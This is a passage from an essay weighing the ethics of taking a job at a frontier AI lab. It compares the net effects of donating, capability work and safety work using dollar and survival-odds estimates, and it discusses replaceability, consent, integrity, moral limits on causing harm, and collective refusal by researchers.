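| Capability researcher who pledges the matched maximum | $0 | $500,000 | $105,000 | $240,000 | +$23,000 |
| Safety researcher who gives nothing | $400,000 | $0 | $21,000 | $0 | +$253,000 |

The capability researcher who donates nothing does harm if any share of her work is additional. If that share is a quarter, the harm is $26,000. She does good only if speeding up AI is itself good, for example because it prevents a hardware overhang or puts a careful lab in the lead.

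She might also do safety work later. Three years of training models would cost $210,000, and one year as the safety researcher in the table would more than make up for it. 80,000 Hours takes this kind of argument seriously but is wary of it, because people can use it to justify unethical actions. It also warns about "golden handcuffs", pay that rewards staying and leads some people to leave later than they think they should.

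The donor's result is so close to zero that almost any input can change its sign. It turns negative if the additional share is below 0.61, if an hour of lost time costs more than $280,000, or if Anthropic's shares fall by more than 7%. It also turns negative if less than three-quarters of her giving, in either job, goes to safety work, because this reduces her safety gifts without reducing the harm. The corrections that cut half an hour to about five minutes would instead raise her result to $82,000.

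The comparison depends most on how much she would have given as a quant. If she would have given only 5% of her pay, or $40,000, taking the lab job results in $223,000 more in donations. The donation argument for joining a lab is therefore stronger the less someone would have given from finance. It is weakest for committed donors, who are the people most likely to make it.

If lost time is priced high enough, no donor could give enough to make up for it. Someone who had spent decades on Wall Street argued that the people who turned mortgages into securities before the 2008 crisis could not have undone the harm by giving away everything they earned. The lab employee in the example receives about $1.55 million a year in shares, salary and match. If an hour costs more than $3.1 million, about fifteen times the figure used here, giving away all of it would not make up for the time lost through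 her work.

The safety researcher's result is positive only if her research reduces risk more than it speeds up AI. Critics who think the labs' safety work mainly helps them build larger models would put its value near zero, which would make her result negative. The additional share affects only the size of the result, unless she would have donated while working in finance. If she would have given $240,000 a year, her result falls to $13,000, and it turns negative if the additional share is below 0.63. The share could easily be that low at a lab with many good applicants for its safety jobs.

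### Hours against odds

Some people compare the effects by the odds of survival instead of dollars. In a discussion of the critic who tells every engineer to stay away from frontier labs, one commenter supposed that the labs had a 20% chance of building superintelligence that does what people intend. The commenter thought that raising that chance to 20.01% would be an extraordinary achievement for one recruit.

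Another commenter thought 20% was much too high but accepted it for the sake of argument, and supposed that nonprofit researchers had an 80% chance of solving the problem given enough time. The recruit would then do net harm if she sped up AI enough to lower that chance by 0.0025 percentage points.

The commenter did not say where 0.0025 came from, but it is correct if success by either group would be enough and the two groups' chances are independent. The recruit's 0.01 points help only if the nonprofits fail, which happens 20% of the time, so they raise the overall chance of success by 0.002 points. A loss of 0.0025 points for the nonprofits matters only if the labs fail, which happens 80% of the time, so it lowers the overall chance by the same 0.002 points.

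The nonprofits have 80% odds only if they get enough time, which nobody expects in a race. If their real odds were 10%, the recruit's contribution would matter 90% of the time, and she would have to lower their odds by about 0.011 points to cancel it. The two groups' chances are also probably not independent. One participant argued that outside research is wasted unless a lab employs people who can apply it, while the critic thought ordinary capability staff could follow a good enough manual.

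To compare these odds with the estimates of acceleration, suppose an extra year would raise the nonprofits' odds by ten points. The odds would then fall by 0.0025 points if AI arrived about two hours and ten minutes sooner. A capability researcher who makes AI arrive half an hour sooner for each year she works would take more than four years to lower the odds that much. The safety researcher in the table would take about 22 years, so she does far more good than harm if she really adds 0.01 points.

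It is doubtful that one more safety researcher would add 0.01 points. Two thousand researchers who each added that much would account for the labs' entire 20%, and an additional one would probably add less than the average. If she adds only a hundredth as much, the break-even point falls to 79 seconds, and the six minutes lost each year by hiring her outweigh the benefit. The result therefore depends on how much one more researcher adds, which nobody has measured. Replaceability doesn't help to settle it, because it shrinks both the gain in the lab's odds and the loss of time.

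The commenters' underlying disagreement was about how researchers might solve alignment. The one who favoured joining expected the solution to look much like ordinary deep-learning research and thought purely theoretical approaches were almost certain to fail. The other believed the labs were only pretending to try. Someone who holds the second view will estimate the recruit's contribution as near zero, however small her effect on the pace of AI.

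### Why some people reject the sum

The expression allows enough good to cancel any harm, but many people think some harms can't be offset this way. 80,000 Hours gives the example of a surgeon who kills one person and uses the organs to save five. Almost everyone thinks this is wrong, even though four more people survive. By default, 80,000 Hours advises against taking a job that directly causes significant harm, even for the sake of a greater good.

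On this view, the physicist has a duty not to help with a reckless project, whatever the next candidate would do in her place. In its guide to the labs, 80,000 Hours says there is a "strong common-sense moral case" against doing work that a person believes is harmful overall, even if it would get done anyway. This argument applies only once she has concluded that the work is harmful, and doesn't show that it is.

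Most people who accept such duties also accept exceptions. 80,000 Hours has the impression that many philosophers would allow a serious harm if the benefits were about 100 times larger, though some would accept 10 times and others would require more than 1,000. Two to five times may be enough if the harm is only a side effect. In the table, the benefit of the donor's gifts is about five times the harm, and she doesn't intend the danger, so she might narrowly qualify for an exception.

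But the article also considers whether the people harmed have consented. It compares a hedge fund that profits at other investors' expense to someone who wins money from a friend at poker, because the losers in both cases knew the risks. People outside the labs have not agreed to the risks from AI. Carlsmith thinks no private company should be in a position to impose such a risk on every living human, although he joined one that he believes is imposing it.

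MacAskill's answer to the problem of consent starts from carbon dioxide emissions, which harm everyone slightly. Someone who prevents more emissions than she causes therefore leaves everyone a little better off. The risk of an AI catastrophe is similar because it falls on nearly everybody. If the donor's gifts lower that risk by more than her work raises it, she protects the same people she endangers. Unlike the surgeon, she sacrifices nobody, and the people affected would want her to take the job.

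This is a good answer if the calculation is right, but the donor's lead of $23,000 is far too small to rely on. MacAskill accepts that causing a harm is usually more wrong than producing an equal benefit is right. He also defends the petrochemical engineer partly because she would emit no more than her replacement. That defence doesn't cover the physicist's effect on the pace of AI if she adds two-thirds of a researcher to the field.

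Another objection concerns the worker's integrity. The philosopher Bernard Williams imagined George, a man who opposes chemical weapons and is offered a job at a factory that makes them. If he refuses, someone more enthusiastic will take the job. Williams thought George still had a strong reason to refuse, because the work would violate his deepest commitments.

MacAskill replies that such commitments can rest on a mistake. Someone may hate the idea of working for an oil company because its employees usually damage the climate, without seeing that she could protect the climate better by working there and donating. Friedrich Engels hated his job at a capitalist firm but kept it to support Karl Marx, and MacAskill thinks this showed more integrity than resigning would have. The physicist could train models for a similar reason. Most recruits from finance probably have no commitment against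 working at AI labs, but they are also unlikely to be weighing the harm.

80,000 Hours thinks that even someone who cares only about consequences should be reluctant to act on a calculation like this. The options that look best are often those whose benefits people have overestimated, and people should be especially careful when they stand to gain personally. A physicist who calculates that she should accept several million dollars in shares therefore has good reason to check her inputs. She also can't be sure that only consequences matter. In a survey of 931 professional philosophers cited by 80,000 Hours, 24% accepted or leaned towards that view.

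People on both sides have been suspected of self-interest. One of the two commenters who argued about odds suspected that people believe ordinary deep learning will solve alignment because it lets them take enjoyable, well-paid jobs without guilt. The other had heard people say the same about theoretical alignment researchers, who get enjoyable jobs at nonprofits.

Carlsmith thinks safety researchers who work at harmful organisations are acting rightly as well as doing good, so his defence of them applies here too. If he is correct, a critic who shows that a lab does harm overall must also explain why a particular person should not work there.

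### When many people make the same choice

The anonymous adviser who compared one new researcher to 6,000 conference authors added that the argument does not apply to "big actors, like significant labs or funders". But if a few hundred physicists all accept the argument, together they can have as much effect as a big actor, even though each is right that her contribution is tiny.

Judging the recruits as a group doesn't always change the answer. If each of 150 recruits adds half an hour of AI progress, together they add about three days. Their gifts and safety work add up too, so if each recruit does more good than harm, so does the group. The answer can change only if the group's effect differs from the sum of its members' effects.

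Suppose a lab would cancel its next model if 300 of its researchers refused to work on it, and everyone knows that only ten will refuse. Each researcher can truthfully say that her own refusal would change nothing, yet together they could stop the project. Marginal reasoning, which counts only the effect of one person's choice, fails here because everyone knows that no one acting alone can bring the total to 300. If nobody knows how many refusals the lab could withstand, each researcher has some chance of making the decisive refusal, and marginal reasoning can count that chance.

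Carlsmith mentions a more ambitious version from decision theory. A person whose reasoning resembles other people's should expect them to reach the same conclusion, so she should choose the policy she would want all of them to follow. This reasoning might imply that Anthropic should leave the race, because it wants every lab to leave. Carlsmith replies that some competitors say they would race whatever anyone else did. They don't reason as Anthropic does, so Anthropic's leaving would not lead them to leave.

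The same is true of many of the quants who would take the physicist's place. If 200 physicists refused lab jobs because they feared AI, less worried people would fill part of the gap. If the additional share is two-thirds, the field would lose 133 researchers, and if it is a quarter, the field would lose 50. Replaceability therefore still matters when many people refuse together. But at half an hour of delay per researcher per year, losing even 50 would slow AI by about a day for every year the loss lasted, and losing 133 would slow it by nearly three days.

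Holden Karnofsky, now at Anthropic, rejected the comparison with a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would prefer to stop together but each feels forced to continue. He told the podcast host Wiblin that not everyone in AI wishes they could slow down. If he is right, the physicist's refusal may have no agreement to support. But in the July 2026 statement, lab employees blamed competitive pressure for the companies' inability to slow down alone, which suggests that at least some of the people involved do feel trapped.

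She could also influence people who don't yet reason as she does. 80,000 Hours warns that someone who takes a harmful job makes it more acceptable to others, who probably won't use it to do good. This effect is largest for people who do something unusual and have a large audience, and few new physics PhDs have such an audience. She could do more by making a conditional pledge, for example to refuse lab work if 300 other researchers did the same. She would be free to take the job if too few signed, but if enough did, their combined refusal would be large enough to affect the lab's plans.
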